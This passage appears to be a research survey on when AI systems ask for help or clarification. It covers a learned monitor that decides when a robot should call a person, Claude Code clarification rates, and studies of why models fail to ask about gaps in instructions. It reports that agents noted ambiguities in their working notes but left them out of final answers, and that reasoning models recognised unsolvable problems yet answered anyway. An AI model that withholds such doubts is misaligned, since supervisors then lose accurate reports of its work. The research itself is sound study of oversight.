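A robot's uncertainty is spread over many small movements. In *INSIGHT*, Karli, Shangguan and Fitzgerald (2025) worked with π0-FAST, a model that turns camera images and an instruction such as "lift the carrot" into a sequence of symbols that encode motion. They trained a small separate network to determine from four measures of uncertainty for each symbol whether the robot should call for help.

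This monitor needs examples of when help was necessary. To provide them, the researchers either had an expert label every step or recorded only whether the whole attempt succeeded. On 160 attempts at four tasks in a toy kitchen, the monitor trained on individual steps caught 78 percent of the steps that needed help, and 80 percent of its requests for help were justified. A conformal threshold on the overall uncertainty of each step caught slightly more, 82 percent, but only about a third of its requests were justified. The order in which the uncertainty rises and falls evidently helps predict when help is needed, and a single total omits that order.

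The training labels largely determined when the robot asked for help. In failed attempts, the monitor trained on individual steps first called for help at about step 6 and did so on 47 percent of steps. The monitor trained on outcomes first called at about step 8 and did so on 10 percent of steps. In successful attempts, the outcome-trained monitor called on under 1 percent of steps, compared with 5 percent for the step-trained one. All the methods got worse when the researchers moved the objects or introduced new ones.

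An expert labeled a step as needing help if the movement didn't advance the task. The monitor therefore learned to detect poor progress, whatever the cause. A robot that smoothly puts the wrong bowl in the microwave might not trigger it. The monitor is still more promising than the CoinRun agents that asked for help mostly at the wall, because it often requested help before a failure became irreversible.

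### How often deployed agents stop to ask

Laboratories have published little about whether their models ask for clarification when instructions fall short. The main figures are Anthropic's, for its programming agent Claude Code. The software company Cosmic reports that on the most complex goals, Claude asked for clarification in 16.4 percent of turns, while people interrupted it in 7.1 percent. According to Anthropic's chart captions, reproduced by MarketNews, the comparison covers 500,000 interactive sessions, and both rates rise with the complexity of the goal. Part of the analysis covers users who signed up after September 19, 2025, so the data date from late 2025 or later.

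Most of these stops had little to do with an incomplete request. Darwin AI's *How Much Freedom Do We Give AI Agents* lists the most common reasons: Claude stopped to offer a choice between approaches in 35 percent of cases, to gather diagnostic information in 21 percent, and to clarify a vague request in 13 percent. If the last share also held for the most complex goals, Claude would have stopped to clarify a vague request in about 2 percent of turns.

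These numbers don't show whether that is too many or too few, because they count the questions Claude asked but not how many were needless or how many gaps in its instructions it didn't ask about. Interruptions are a poor measure of those gaps, since people can interrupt only when they notice a problem. The sessions were also interactive, with a person there to reply, whereas an agent that runs overnight has more reason to guess.

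### A missing ability or a trained habit

Models might fail to ask because they can't detect gaps in their instructions, or because training has taught them to answer anyway. Better prompts and rewards should make a model that notices a gap more likely to ask about it, but they can't make up for an inability to detect gaps.

How often a model asks doesn't show which of these explanations is right. GPT-5.2 asked in 97 percent of attempts on one set of tasks but wasn't especially good at choosing its questions. Gemini 3 Flash asked in half of its attempts on those tasks but in none of the software repairs. Experiments are more informative when they compare complete and incomplete versions of the same task, or check what a model has recognized when it doesn't ask.

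Several results suggest that models can detect when instructions fall short but don't habitually say so. Given a suitable prompt and a chance to ask, Gemini 3.1 Pro almost perfectly distinguished the tasks with two possible columns from their complete versions. Agents acknowledged ambiguities in their working notes but left them out of their final answers, and reasoning models distinguished unsolvable problems internally but didn't abstain from answering. Models also abstained less after reasoning training, which fits this explanation, though the training could also have damaged their ability to detect such problems.

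Other results are hard to explain by habit alone. The older models that Su and Cardie tested called many clear questions ambiguous even when judging ambiguity was their only task. The permissive prompt in *Ambig-DS* removed most of the agents' reluctance to ask, but many of their questions were then about style, which suggests that they didn't know what information was missing.

Why models fail to ask probably depends on the kind of gap. When a task presented two visible options or lacked something needed to begin work, the best models of early 2026 could often notice the problem, and habit was the main obstacle to asking. When a familiar default could fill the gap, they asked much less reliably, though they may still have noticed it. GPT-5.4, instructed to ask only when essential, may have seen that the scoring rule was missing and judged the usual one good enough. If so, it misjudged how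 much the answer mattered to its supervisor, which Soares and Fallenstein hoped an intelligent system would work out for itself.
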